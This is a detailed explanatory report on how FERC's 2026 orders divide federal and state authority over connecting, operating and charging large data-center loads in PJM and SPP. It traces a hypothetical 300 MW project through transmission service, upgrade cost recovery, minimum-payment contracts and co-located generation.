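PJM's ordinary network service is designed for a utility that may need to serve its whole load at any time. If the lines near the 300 MW project can reliably carry only 180 MW more, the project may have to wait for upgrades before the utility can promise full service. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff should offer other options to large loads willing to limit their use of the grid.

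The three services come from the case on co-located loads. An interim, nonfirm network service would let the project start before the upgrades are complete, provided the project could cut its use when the grid could not serve it. The other two services are permanent, and the utility would reserve a fixed quantity, say 180 MW, either as firm service or as nonfirm service that PJM can interrupt. The project would need controls that keep its withdrawals within the approved level.

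SPP's conditional service, which FERC approved in June, is similar to the interim service. It is for large loads that lack enough generation or transmission for firm service, and it delivers power when capacity is available. It can last up to seven years, a limit FERC saw as an incentive for customers to secure what they need for firm service.

Commissioner Judy Chang was more cautious about extending these services to other loads and regions. In her concurrence, she called them "a fundamental paradigm shift" and warned that they would mean running the grid with less margin. She asked each region to explain how they would affect reliability, planning and other customers. Commissioner David Rosner was more enthusiastic and argued that flexible customers could connect faster and avoid unnecessary upgrades.

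Even if FERC approves the services, the utility, as the Eligible Customer, would normally have to request one of them for the 300 MW project. The developer would also need a retail contract that allows interruptions, preferably in return for a lower bill. If the utility refuses to offer one, the developer's complaint about those retail terms belongs before the state commission.

### When a federal duty reaches the data center

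These duties formally fall on the Eligible Customer, which for the 300 MW project is the utility. The operating rules bind the customer once it has a service agreement. But the utility needs the developer's cooperation to limit how quickly the data center increases its demand, or to prove that the developer controls its site. It would have to include matching requirements in a retail contract that the state commission oversees.

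Lawyers already describe some of the duties as the data center's own. Akin's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) says that a cost recovery agreement would ensure that "large load customers bear the risks and costs" of network upgrades. FERC proposed to put that obligation on the Eligible Customer, though large load customers may well end up paying.

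#### Readiness rules

FERC can argue that a readiness rule only controls access to a federal study. Speculative requests delay other utilities' projects and can lead to unnecessary upgrades, so FERC has a legitimate reason to discourage them. The rule does not set a retail price or determine who supplies the data center. Under the Supreme Court's 2016 decision on demand response, it would not become a retail rule merely because it makes retail service slower or more expensive.

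A state could answer that its law requires the utility to serve any customer that meets the state commission's conditions. If the federal tariff does not allow a study for a customer that has not bought its land, PJM would in effect be deciding which retail customers the utility can serve and when. The utility could not meet the land requirement itself, because only the developer can buy the land.

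FERC's position seems stronger if the utility can choose how to show readiness, for example by posting security itself. The state's objection is much more serious if the federal tariff requires specific clauses in the retail contract. FERC has left room for the utility to choose by suggesting that either milestones or financial commitments might be enough.

#### Remote disconnection

The power to disconnect a data center is harder to separate from retail service. Grid operators already order utilities to cut demand in emergencies, but the utility normally chooses which customers lose power. A state can argue that this choice is a term of retail supply, as is whether a customer has firm or interruptible service. A federal rule that singles out data centers would replace the state's decision about whom to cut off first.

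FERC's best reply is that a large load can threaten the interstate grid within seconds, so the grid operator must be able to disconnect it. PJM would control a withdrawal from the transmission system without changing the retail price. FERC wrote of disconnection "when necessary to maintain reliability" and gave preventing damage to transmission equipment as an example.

FERC would probably have a good case for a brief disconnection that prevents equipment damage or a wider outage. Its case would be weaker if PJM could disconnect data centers whenever generation was scarce, because PJM would then be choosing which retail customers get a limited supply. FERC asked PJM to address the conditions for disconnection but did not set them, so the eventual tariff language will largely determine how serious the state's objection is.

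#### Ramp rates and enforcement

Ramp-rate and ride-through rules also govern how a retail customer uses power, but they address electrical effects at the transmission connection and do not determine the price or the supplier. They are therefore easier to defend than a broad right to disconnect, although a state could still call them conditions of retail service.

If the 300 MW project broke a ramp limit, PJM would enforce its service agreement against the utility, and the utility would enforce its retail contract against the data center. If the state commission had refused to allow a matching clause in the retail contract, the utility might be liable to PJM for conduct it could not control. The utility could argue that the federal tariff overrides the refusal, but FERC could not write the retail contract. The developer should ask to see the federal service agreement before signing the retail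 contract.

NERC may give the federal government a more direct way to impose operating duties on data centers. Rosner noted that NERC is working on registration criteria and reliability standards for large computing loads and aims to finish the first phase in 2026. If those standards apply to data centers themselves, the utility would no longer have to pass on every operating duty through its retail contract.

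### What the commissioners said about state authority

All five commissioners supported the order, but their separate statements suggest different views of how far FERC might go later. Chang hoped FERC's decision not to adopt Wright's broad claim would reassure state regulators. She also invited them to tell her about any jurisdictional concerns with the preliminary findings, which suggests she considered the question of operating rules still open.

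Commissioner Lindsay See wrote that FERC should clarify "the parts of this national issue we own" and help others with theirs. She said the order should support state efforts, not override them. She also quoted the policy statement in section 201(a). A state could cite her words as evidence of what FERC intended, but not as a separate limit on FERC's power.

Rosner said the orders respected the "long-standing jurisdictional line" between FERC and the states. He emphasized state authority over infrastructure permits and over dividing transmission charges among retail customers. Chairman Laura Swett mentioned respect for states' rights but said little about where federal authority ends.

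Commissioner David LaCerte took the broadest view of FERC's authority, writing that the agency had shown "considerable restraint in asserting the full scope of our jurisdiction". He quoted the Supreme Court's 2002 statement that federal authority over interstate transmission does not depend on whether the buyer is a reseller or a consumer. That statement supports a broad reading of FERC's power over transmission, but it doesn't show that a rule for disconnecting a retail customer is a transmission rule.

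These statements don't bind FERC, so a utility or state commission should rely first on the order all five commissioners joined. In that order, FERC said it did not intend to intrude on state authority over retail service.

### The 300 MW project, step by step

The table shows who would have authority over each step if PJM's tariff included the kinds of provisions FERC described.

| Step | What happens | Who has authority |
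|---|---|---|
| Application to the utility | The developer submits its site, schedule and expected demand | The state commission, over the utility's retail procedures |
| Request for transmission | The utility tells PJM about the load and its delivery point, pays any fee and shows readiness | FERC |
| Engineering study | The utility, as transmission owner, studies its 230 kV network, and PJM studies the wider region | FERC, over the procedure and deadline |
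| Choice of upgrades | Engineers compare new equipment with ways to use existing lines better | FERC, over the comparison; the state, over siting and permits |
| Retail contract | The developer and utility agree on price, contract length and matching operating duties | The state commission |
| Transmission agreement | The utility and PJM add the load and its operating requirements | FERC |
| Connection and operation | The utility connects the site, which must then follow both sets of rules | The state, for now, over the connection; FERC, over the transmission agreement |

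A developer may see the two applications as one. Suppose the developer applies to the utility in January, but the utility does not send PJM a complete request until April. FERC described a study that takes 60 to 90 days from receipt of the request, so a federal time limit might not start until April. The developer would have to take a complaint about the first three months to the state commission, while a missed study deadline in July would be a federal matter.

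The start date could cause disputes, because the same utility requests the transmission and studies its local network. Its retail office might have all the necessary information months before its transmission engineers consider the request complete. PJM could avoid many such disputes by defining exactly what makes a request complete and requiring the utility to record the date.

#### A load of 40 MW

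If the project were 40 MW and still connected at 230 kV, it would fall below the 50 MW threshold that FERC suggested for PJM. The utility would need transmission to serve it, but the special fees, deadlines and operating rules for large loads would not apply unless PJM chose a lower threshold. FERC suggested 50 MW because larger loads create greater operating problems, not because its authority over transmission begins there.

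FERC's suggested definition counts all the load at one site, even if the site has several points of interconnection. A developer therefore could not avoid the rules by dividing a 300 MW site among eight connections of less than 40 MW each.

#### A connection at 34.5 kV

A 300 MW data center would be far too large for an ordinary 34.5 kV line, but a 40 MW project might use several. Neither the size nor the voltage of the 40 MW project would meet FERC's suggested definition for PJM. Under SPP's definition, the project would count as a large load if the lines were part of the transmission system, since the threshold at that voltage is 10 MW.

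If the lines were local distribution instead, the state would regulate their use to deliver retail power. The utility might still need to request more transmission at the substation that feeds them. FERC could regulate the study of that request while the state regulated the local connection, even if the same engineer worked on both.

#### A state with retail choice

In a state that lets customers choose their supplier, the 300 MW project might buy power from a company that owns no lines. If that supplier also bought the transmission service, it would become the Eligible Customer and take on the federal duties. The local transmission owner would still study the network, and the supplier would need information from both the owner and the data center. If the data center switched suppliers, someone would have to take over the old supplier's operating duties.

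If the data center instead bought unbundled transmission, it would sign the federal service agreement itself. PJM could then enforce a ramp limit against it without relying on a clause in a retail contract.

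## Who pays for grid upgrades, and where federal rates end

Transmission costs reach retail bills in two stages. FERC sets what transmission customers, mostly utilities, pay for the interstate grid. State commissions then decide how each utility recovers its share from households, businesses and data centers. A state can choose which of its retail customers pay a federal charge, but it generally cannot reduce the charge. So when a data center needs expensive new lines, protecting other customers from the cost depends on both FERC and the states.

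### From the transmission owner to the retail bill

PJM divides its region into pricing zones, most of them built around one transmission owner. Each owner has a formula in the federal tariff that adds up its yearly costs, including depreciation, taxes, upkeep and a return on its investment. In simplified form, the yearly price of network service per megawatt is this total, called the revenue requirement, divided by the zone's peak load. A utility pays that price for each megawatt its customers draw at the peak.

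The effect of a new line on these prices depends partly on who plans it. When a transmission owner plans a local upgrade, customers in its own zone pay the whole cost. For larger regional projects needed for reliability, PJM charges half the cost to all zones in proportion to their peak load and half to each zone according to its calculated use of the new facility. It divides the cost of smaller regional projects by calculated use alone. Regional projects that serve data centers in Virginia can therefore raise transmission charges in New Jersey.

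Who pays also depends on how a project requests service. Under PJM's federal tariff, a buyer that goes through the federal queue must pay the full cost of upgrades needed only because of its request. The hypothetical 300 MW project stays out of that queue because its utility already buys network service, so everyone in the zone normally shares the cost of local upgrades through the price they pay.

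Many utilities then collect their transmission costs through a separate line on the retail bill. The Kansas Legislature's *Electric utility recovery of certain transmission costs* (2023) allows such a charge, and Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, has a similar one. The state commission decides how much of the total each class of customer pays, and it can put data centers in their own class.

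### Why a state cannot refuse a federal charge

If a utility owes $50 million for a line that PJM planned mainly for data centers in another state, the filed rate doctrine prevents its state commission from making the utility's shareholders absorb the cost. Under a 1986 Supreme Court decision quoted by the Congressional Research Service, states must give rates filed with FERC "binding effect" when they set retail rates.

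The doctrine forbids what the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has called "trapping costs," where a utility has to pay the FERC-approved rate but cannot recover it from its customers. States also may not second-guess how FERC allocated a cost or investigate whether the allocation was prudent, even if FERC never investigated that itself.

*Entergy Louisiana, Inc. v. Louisiana Public Service Commission* (Justice Thomas, 2003) applied the filed rate doctrine to a federal tariff that left the precise allocation to the utility's discretion. The ruling makes it hard for a state to challenge the yearly results of PJM's formulas by arguing that FERC approved only the formula and the transmission owner calculated the amount.

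States have some room to question whether a utility should have bought a cheaper alternative, as a Pennsylvania court recognized in 1983 for wholesale power purchases. This exception is of little use against a network transmission charge, because a utility in a PJM zone has no other grid to buy from.

A utility can in principle leave its grid operator, but that is a drastic way to avoid one charge. In 2026, Kansas lawmakers considered a bill that would have required the state commission to press for lower regional transmission spending and, if that failed, to plan how Kansas utilities could reduce their obligations to future projects. Grady (2026), in *Opposition Testimony to HB 2483*, testified for the commission's staff that a utility cannot reduce those obligations without starting to withdraw entirely from its grid operator, SPP.

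States can still decide which retail customers pay. In a later case about payments among Entergy's utilities, the Fifth Circuit quoted FERC's view that states handle that question.

### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented. A zone has a yearly revenue requirement of $570 million and a peak load of 5,700 MW, so network service costs $100,000 per megawatt a year. The transmission owner spends $120 million on local upgrades for the 300 MW project. If yearly costs are 12 percent of the investment, the upgrades add $14.4 million a year to the revenue requirement. Nothing else in the zone changes.

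| Project load at the peak | Yearly price per MW | Charge for the project | Other customers pay | Top-up that holds others at $570 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | $97,400 | $29.2 million | $555.2 million | None |
| 100 MW | $100,759 | $10.1 million | $574.3 million | $4.4 million |
| None | $102,526 | $0 | $584.4 million | $14.4 million |

If the whole project comes online, other customers save almost $15 million a year, because the project pays for the upgrades and part of the existing grid. They break even if the project draws 144 MW. If it draws less, they pay more than they did before the utility agreed to serve it.

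The top-up is an extra payment that the transmission owner subtracts from its revenue requirement before calculating the price. At 100 MW, it must be $4.4 million, slightly more than the others' $4.3 million increase, because the subtraction also lowers the project's own charge. The project then pays $10 million in ordinary charges plus the $4.4 million top-up, for a total of $14.4 million, which equals the cost of the upgrades.

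Only some of the "other customers" are customers of the project's utility. Suppose a city utility accounts for a tenth of the other customers' load. If the project never arrives, the city's yearly charge rises from $57 million to $58.4 million. The state commission could make the developer compensate households served by the project's utility, but that payment would not reduce the city's charge unless the transmission owner also credited it in the federal rate.

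### What FERC proposed for PJM

In paragraphs 66 to 84 of its June order, FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff does too little to prevent such cost shifting. As with the engineering study, it based its authority on how upgrade costs affect transmission rates. Many commenters worried that households would subsidize data centers. FERC said it shared the concern but could address only cost shifts among transmission customers.

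#### Public data on upgrades

PJM already publishes each transmission project's status, cost, cost allocation and main reason. But when the reason given is "load growth", the source could be a data center or new homes. FERC wants PJM to post searchable data in one place showing how much load large customers have proposed to add in each zone, which upgrades each service request requires, and the expected cost of those upgrades.

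State regulators had asked for this kind of help. At a joint meeting with FERC in February 2026, Martz, the chair of Iowa's utility commission, said that a state that "can't see the driver" of a transmission cost cannot assign the cost to whoever caused it. With the proposed data, the commission regulating the 300 MW project's utility could see the $120 million of equipment and decide whether to charge data centers more of its cost. FERC asked states whether they would need more detail.

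The proposal covers only upgrades from local planning, because FERC's rules for regional planning already require more openness. A state trying to trace its share of a large regional line would therefore get less help. Regional lines are also harder to attribute to a single cause, since planners may justify one line by several data centers, retiring power plants and ordinary growth together. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because if a small zone has only one proposed data center, even a total for the zone could reveal that data center's plans.

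#### A minimum payment with security

FERC also proposed a standard cost recovery agreement among PJM, the transmission owner and the Eligible Customer. If the customer takes less transmission service than planned, it would still make a minimum contribution toward the owner's revenue requirement. The customer would post security for that payment, and the owner would credit the money to its federal rate. FERC thought owners should explain the credits in a separate worksheet each year, which would let other customers check that they had received them.

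The preliminary formula bases the minimum on the megawatts requested. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* interprets the contribution as covering part of the cost of running the existing grid as well as the new equipment. In the example, a minimum equal to the full charge on 300 MW would be $29.2 million a year, about twice what is needed to keep the total paid by other customers at $570 million. Those customers would then pay $555.2 million whether or not the project arrived.

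A developer could fairly object that this goes beyond preventing a cost shift and guarantees other customers a saving. It would also be costly for a data center that plans to start at 100 MW and grow. FERC said other methods might be reasonable, including ones that account for the time between building the upgrades and reaching full load. It asked for evidence on the right minimum and security, and the operators proposed their own answers in later filings.

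For the 300 MW project, the local utility is both the transmission owner and the Eligible Customer, so it would in effect be promising to pay itself. The promise still protects the city utility, since the credit lowers the price the city pays. But without a matching retail contract with the developer, the local utility would probably ask the state commission to let it collect the shortfall from its other retail customers, and the filed rate doctrine would make that request hard to refuse. A state that wants the developer to pay should have the retail contract in place before the utility signs the federal one.

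FERC would let the utility count security the developer has already posted under a retail agreement. It also asked whether a direct contract between the transmission owner and the data center could replace the utility's agreement if the contract protected other customers at least as well.

### Guarantees based on megawatts instead of cost

Several utilities had already signed contracts of this kind. FERC's *Order Accepting Transmission Security Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms of one between ComEd and Aligned Data Centers, for a campus in Coal City, Illinois. Each year, ComEd compares the transmission charges that Aligned or its power supplier has paid with a committed amount. If the charges fall short, Aligned pays the difference, up to a cap. Aligned must also maintain a letter of credit and pay a fee if it ends the contract early. ComEd told FERC that it would credit these payments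 in its federal rate.

The committed amount is 80 percent of the charges on 80 percent of the scheduled load or, read literally, 64 percent of the full charge. For the 300 MW project, that equals the full charge on 192 MW, a little over $19 million a year, which would more than cover the $14.4 million in the example.

A minimum payment based on megawatts at the ordinary price would not protect other customers if the upgrades cost much more. Suppose the upgrades add $40 million a year. Even if all 300 MW arrives and the project pays the ordinary price on every megawatt, which would satisfy any such minimum, the other customers pay $579.5 million, $9.5 million more than before. In this example, they pay more than before whenever the upgrades add over $30 million a year, which corresponds to $250 million of equipment.

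Commissioner Judy Chang made this argument in her concurrence to the Aligned order. She gave the example of a 600 MW customer that guarantees to pay for 450 MW. If it uses no more than that and its upgrades cost more than about $200 million, other customers' rates rise. The guarantee might last eight to ten years, while customers pay for the equipment over perhaps 40. She repeated the warning in March, when FERC accepted ComEd's contract with another developer, PowerHouse Hillwood (*Docket No. ER26-1032-000*).

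ComEd answered that 6,700 MW of new load would need only $950 million in upgrades and would lower everyone else's rates. ComEd may well be right, but Chang pointed out that its calculation assumed customers would pay for their full load, though the contracts guarantee less, and that the cost estimates were preliminary. The Illinois attorney general also objected that ComEd had not shown its contracts would cover the cost of the facilities. In a state case, Microsoft, which would be a paying customer, similarly complained that the minimum payments were based on ComEd's expected revenue rather than the costs that might shift to others.

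A FERC policy dating from 1994 could help. A transmission provider may charge a new customer the higher of the average price, with the upgrades included, or the cost of the upgrades alone, but not both. If the upgrades cost $14.4 million, the average price is higher, and the project pays $29.2 million. If they cost $40 million, the upgrade cost is higher, and charging it to the project would keep what everyone else pays at $570 million.

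*Commissioner Chang's Concurrence* on a similar contract between Amazon and PECO, a Pennsylvania utility, suggested applying this policy to large loads. Chairman Laura Swett and Commissioner David LaCerte replied in the Aligned case that the policy permits the higher charge but does not require it. Commissioner Lindsay See wrote in June that FERC was continuing to put most upgrade costs into the average price. For now, a state should not assume that a federal agreement will recover the full cost of unusually expensive upgrades.

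FERC's acceptance of the ComEd contracts is also weak evidence that their terms are adequate. FERC relied on the Mobile-Sierra presumption, named after two Supreme Court cases, that a freely negotiated contract is just and reasonable unless it seriously harms the public interest. Chang stressed that FERC had not independently assessed the terms. The two companies negotiated for themselves, and nobody represented ComEd's other customers.

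### What state tariffs do

State large-load tariffs differ in whom they cover and what they guarantee. Chang cited a database that listed more than 60 of them, approved or proposed, by November 2025.

Kansas's state commission approved a settlement on November 6, 2025 for new loads above 75 MW served by Evergy's two Kansas utilities, according to *CURB News* (2025), a newsletter from the Citizens' Utility Ratepayer Board, the state's consumer advocate. The settlement includes minimum payments toward transmission costs. Southwest Ledger's *Kansas, Michigan shield ratepayers from data center costs* lists Google, the Data Center Coalition and the Sierra Club among the parties, so large customers will accept such terms in at least some cases.

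In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered AEP Ohio to make new data centers above 25 MW pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four.

**Illinois.** ComEd used to charge a flat $1 million deposit for large projects. Under a plan that state regulators approved in March 2026, the deposit rises by $500,000 for each 100 MW above 200 MW, according to Energy Central's summary of the decision. The 300 MW project would therefore owe about $1.5 million, far less than one year's upgrade cost in the example. Most of the protection has to come from the separate transmission contract. To get service, customers with projects above 50 MW must commit to pay for ten years, whether or not they use the service, according to a ComEd fact sheet. The Illinois commission called its decision an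 "important first step" and opened further proceedings (Dougherty and Hytrek, 2026, *Regulators OK ComEd's plan to increase deposit costs for large-load projects*).

These rules can protect a utility's retail customers from a data center in its own territory, but they work less well for other transmission customers. Buckeye, the Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that a retail tariff has no way to compensate other wholesale buyers when a project fails. TAPS, a group of utilities that depend on other companies' lines, said that states may not require utilities to credit the minimum payments in federal rates. It also did not want FERC to rely on transmission owners to offer such credits voluntarily.

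### Other utilities' failed projects

The Kansas commission told FERC that SPP may plan regional lines around large loads that never appear, leaving existing customers to pay for the expansion. Kansas's tariff cannot solve this problem. Kansas can require a minimum payment from a data center that Evergy serves. But if a data center planned for Oklahoma never appears, Kansas has no contract with the developer and no power over the Oklahoma utility, and Kansas customers may still owe part of the cost of the line.

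When it announced the Evergy plan, the Kansas Corporation Commission said that SPP directs these upgrades and that FERC is responsible for dividing their costs roughly in line with the benefits. A division that is fair when planners approve a line can become unfair if the expected load never arrives, and the Kansas commission cannot correct that by withholding payment from SPP.

FERC used the Kansas argument to support cost recovery agreements in PJM, where the same problem can happen. A federal agreement works better than a state tariff because it can bind a utility in another state. But FERC's proposal may only partly solve the problem, because the minimum payment goes to the "relevant transmission owner", while a regional project may include lines that belong to several owners and whose costs are included in many zones' rates. If the local owner keeps the whole credit in its own zone,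 customers in the other zones don't benefit from the payment.

FERC also said it did not intend to change existing methods of dividing regional costs. An operator that wants to solve the Kansas problem therefore needs to specify how much of each minimum payment goes to the other zones that bear regional charges. State commissions in those zones have good reason to ask that the tariff specify this share.

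### Contracts that belong to both governments

The most direct conflict is over contracts like ComEd's, in which the data center itself guarantees payments toward a federal revenue requirement. The Federal Power Act requires utilities to file contracts that affect the rates FERC regulates. In paragraph 82 of the June order, FERC found that these guarantees directly affect transmission rates and should be filed with it, "whether voluntarily or pursuant to state law". Unlike the findings against PJM's tariff, this one was not preliminary.

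FERC added in footnote 175 that the finding "is in no way intended to preempt or interfere with" state measures, such as large-load tariffs, that guard against cost shifting among retail customers. The table applies the finding and the footnote to terms a state might require.

| Contract term | Does it go to FERC? | What the state controls |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum retail bill that lowers only other retail customers' bills | Probably not | The amount, the length and who benefits |
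| A guaranteed payment credited to the federal transmission rate | Yes, even if state law requires the contract | Whether to require the contract, subject to FERC's review of the payment |
| An exit fee split between retail and transmission costs | At least the part credited to the federal rate | The retail part |

The footnote should be enough to support a state's authority over an ordinary minimum bill. It confirms what the statute already provides, since the charge is a term of a retail sale. A state could also cite the Aligned order, in which FERC said that Illinois keeps its authority over retail service to Aligned, including consumer protections.

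A state guarantee that feeds into the federal rate is harder to defend. FERC's stated intention would help a state in court, but the filed rate doctrine comes from the statute and does not depend on whether FERC wanted to displace a particular state rule. The footnote also mentions only cost shifts among retail customers, so its wording does not cover a state measure meant to protect the city utility, which is a wholesale customer.

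Suppose FERC has accepted a contract under which the developer of the 300 MW project must pay for at least 192 MW of transmission. The state commission later orders a minimum retail bill based on 240 MW. The developer could argue that the state has replaced a payment FERC approved. The state could answer that the developer still makes that payment in full, and that the extra charge only divides the utility's costs among its retail customers. The state's answer seems stronger, but it would be much weaker if the state commission tried to reduce the federal payment or ordered the utility to put the extra money into the transmission rate without FERC's approval.

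NRG Energy, which sells power to retail customers in Illinois, argued that ComEd's proposal would improperly make retail service depend on FERC's approval of a contract that did not yet exist. If FERC rejected the contract, a data center that had met every state requirement might be unable to get service. A state commission could avoid this by specifying an alternative form of security that applies until FERC acts.

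Chang also questioned whether a contract that a customer must sign to get electricity still counts as freely negotiated. If it does not, FERC might have to examine the terms instead of presuming them reasonable. Closer review would benefit other customers, but FERC would then be judging a payment that a state commission had required. In the PECO case, by contrast, Chang warned that utilities could use federal contracts to create "silos" or "loopholes" that keep states from protecting retail customers while FERC barely looks at the terms.

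A developer's most immediate concern will probably be paying twice. If the 300 MW project never comes online, the developer could owe money for the same unused transmission under both a state minimum bill and a federal cost recovery agreement. ComEd promised FERC that it would account for shortfall payments in its federal rate to avoid double recovery. The retail contract should go further and credit any federal shortfall payment against the transmission part of the minimum bill, so that the developer owes the larger of the two amounts rather than their sum.

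## Power plants built for data centers, curtailment and state control of generation

Data centers need power plants as well as power lines, and authority over power plants is harder to divide between FERC and the states. States decide what kinds of plants to plan for and where companies may build them, while FERC regulates wholesale electricity markets and how plants connect to the interstate grid. The overlap between these powers causes the most difficulty in a shortage, when someone has to decide whose electricity to cut.

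FERC has taken a broad view of its authority over connecting power plants that serve data centers, but a much narrower view of its authority over whose power is cut in a shortage. On October 9, 2026, it rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail new data centers first when supply runs short, partly because the plan appeared to regulate retail customers.

### Data centers on a power plant's side of the connection

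National Law Review explains that a co-located load connects on the generator's side of the point where the plant joins the PJM system, so it may have no direct connection to the federally regulated grid. For example, a 1,000 MW nuclear plant could supply a 300 MW data center beside it and send the other 700 MW to the grid. If the plant shuts down, however, the data center may suddenly need 300 MW from other power plants.

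Developers had turned to co-location partly because PJM was slow to connect new plants and customers. PJM's tariff did not address co-location clearly, and Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that transmission owners treated similar projects differently. FERC opened a case on the problem in February 2025 and combined it with a complaint by Constellation, which owns nuclear plants.

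According to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, some parties argued that state commissions, rather than FERC, should regulate retail loads served behind a plant's meter and data centers that contract directly with generators. They had a point about the sale itself, because a data center that buys power from the plant next door and uses it is making a retail purchase, and some of that power may never travel over a transmission line.

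FERC rejected these objections in its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing*, issued on December 18, 2025. It held that it has exclusive authority over how generators connect to the interstate transmission system, including generators that serve a load on their own side of the connection. This claim had stronger legal support than Energy Secretary Chris Wright's claim of authority over load connections, because the D.C. Circuit had already upheld federal rules for plants that connect to sell at wholesale. FERC's authority would be harder to establish under that decision if a plant sold its whole output to the data center.

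FERC left the states to decide who may sell to retail customers, how those customers share costs, and the state's mix of power plants, according to Mondaq's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*. It also declined to settle who governs the connection of retail load, as Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026) points out.

A developer therefore needs a sales arrangement that state law allows, as well as a federal connection agreement. In a state where one utility has the exclusive right to sell electricity at retail, the owner of the nuclear plant probably cannot sell directly to the data center next door, even if another state would allow the sale over identical wires. The owner would have to sell to the utility, which would resell the power under a state tariff.

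The December order also gave power plants more ways to connect. A plant that will use much of its output on site can request rights to send only part of its capacity to the grid, so PJM does not have to study power flows that will never occur. A new plant serving a co-located load can also use the spare part of an existing plant's connection rights and, in some circumstances, get a faster study. FERC (2026) accepted part of PJM's first version of these rules on April 16 and sent part of it back.

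### What a co-located load buys from the grid

FERC required every co-located load in PJM to have an Eligible Customer, and PJM must offer that customer four services. One already existed, and FERC later suggested the other three for large loads without a plant on site.

| Service | What the load may draw from the grid | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | Its full demand, whatever generation it has on site | PJM plans for the full demand |
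| Interim nonfirm service | Whatever PJM can reliably deliver until upgrades for network service are finished | No capacity charge |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed reservation, with penalties for exceeding it | PJM plans only for the reserved amount |
| Nonfirm contract demand | A reservation that PJM can curtail before it curtails firm customers | No capacity charge |

Some parties wanted PJM to treat all co-located load as network load. FERC refused because a data center that can limit its grid withdrawals to a fixed level does not impose the same costs as one that might draw its full demand from the grid. Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* gives the example of a 1,000 MW load with 900 MW of generation that buys 100 MW of firm service.

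This choice has a large effect on capacity costs. At $325 per megawatt-day, the price in PJM's July 2026 capacity auction, 1,000 MW of capacity costs about $119 million a year and 100 MW costs about $12 million, excluding the reserve margin that PJM also buys. In exchange for the lower cost, the data center must cut its demand to 100 MW or pay penalties if the 900 MW plant fails, even if the grid could have carried more.

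Several conditions keep customers from choosing whichever service is cheapest at any given time. A customer must reserve firm service for at least a year, and Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) describes a rule against switching back and forth. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025) adds that a customer cannot combine the interim service with either contract demand service. A customer using the interim service also pays the full network rate for transmission, so it saves only on capacity.

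FERC was also concerned about data centers that take power from plants the region already depends on. According to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, the owner of an existing plant may not withdraw its capacity from the grid to serve a co-located load until the necessary upgrades are in service. This protects the transmission system but doesn't replace the lost generation. If an existing nuclear plant supplies 300 MW to a new data center, the region still has 300 MW less for its other customers.

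In its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on June 18, FERC set terms for the three new services and largely kept its December findings. It again found fault with PJM's netting rules, which let a customer subtract on-site generation from its demand when PJM calculates the customer's charges. Under these rules, large customers could use the grid as a backup without paying for all the backup they might need.

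PJM had proposed to apply the new limit on netting based on the size of the generator. FERC told it to use the size of the load instead and to create a process for exempting certain plants that produce both heat and electricity, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). National Law Review reports that the threshold is 50 MW, so the limit should not affect a typical hospital or university with its own small plant. Parties that still object can take the dispute to a federal appeals court.

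### Faster connections for plants near a large load

In paragraphs 88 to 101 of its June order to PJM, FERC (2026) considered power plants that serve a large load, such as a data center, from a nearby site and limit their output to what that load needs. FERC preliminarily found that it may be unreasonable for PJM to study these plants in much the same way as plants that could send their power anywhere.

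SPP's process for such plants was the model. FERC raised the idea of defining "nearby" as within two substations of the load. Power from a plant that close affects relatively few lines. If a 300 MW gas plant two substations from the hypothetical 300 MW project never produces more than the project uses, engineers can concentrate on the lines between them and on what happens when either suddenly stops. They don't need to test whether the plant's output could reach a city 200 miles away.

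The rule would be less useful where the nearby lines are already full, since the study can be complex even when the distance is short. It would also require controls that hold the plant's output to the load's demand. If the project starts at 100 MW and grows, the plant would have to run well below its capacity for a few years, unless it also has ordinary connection rights.

States might worry that FERC is choosing their power plants by deciding which ones connect first. FERC argued that a faster study does not choose a state's generation mix. That seems legally right, because the state can still refuse a permit or direct its utilities toward other resources, and almost any rule for a connection queue helps some projects more than others. In practice, though, faster studies could have considerable influence on the mix. Unlike a solar farm, a gas plant can follow a data center's demand all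 night, so a process built around matching power plants to data centers would probably speed up more gas plants.

FERC has approved another fast track in PJM that gives states a more direct role. To qualify, a developer needs a state siting commitment, full control of its site, and a verified schedule to start operating within three years, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). The plant must also meet a minimum size. The developer pays a $500,000 study deposit plus $15,000 for each megawatt, or $5 million in total for a 300 MW plant.

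The siting commitment is a useful way to avoid a fight over jurisdiction. FERC sets the terms of the study, while a state that opposes a plant can keep it off the fast track by withholding its commitment. But the track closes at the end of 2027, and PJM intended it for a limited number of large projects.

### PJM's shortage of capacity

Faster studies help only if someone builds the plants. According to an investment newsletter, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity in the July auction for the year beginning in June 2028, 6,831 MW less than its reliability requirement. Only 525 MW of the purchased capacity came from new plants and upgrades to old ones. The price reached the auction's cap, and PJM said the cap and floor did not solve the underlying imbalance between supply and demand.

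The previous auction had also fallen short. PJM's Board expects the trend to continue, with up to 70 GW of large load by 2038, according to PJM's *Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026). A shortfall in the auction means that, if the forecast is right, PJM will have a smaller reserve than it considers safe. Blackouts are not certain, but PJM is more likely to run short during a heat wave or when several plants fail.

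States such as Pennsylvania, which rely on PJM's markets for their supply, still control siting and can influence what gets built. But their commissions usually cannot order a local utility to build a plant for a new data center.

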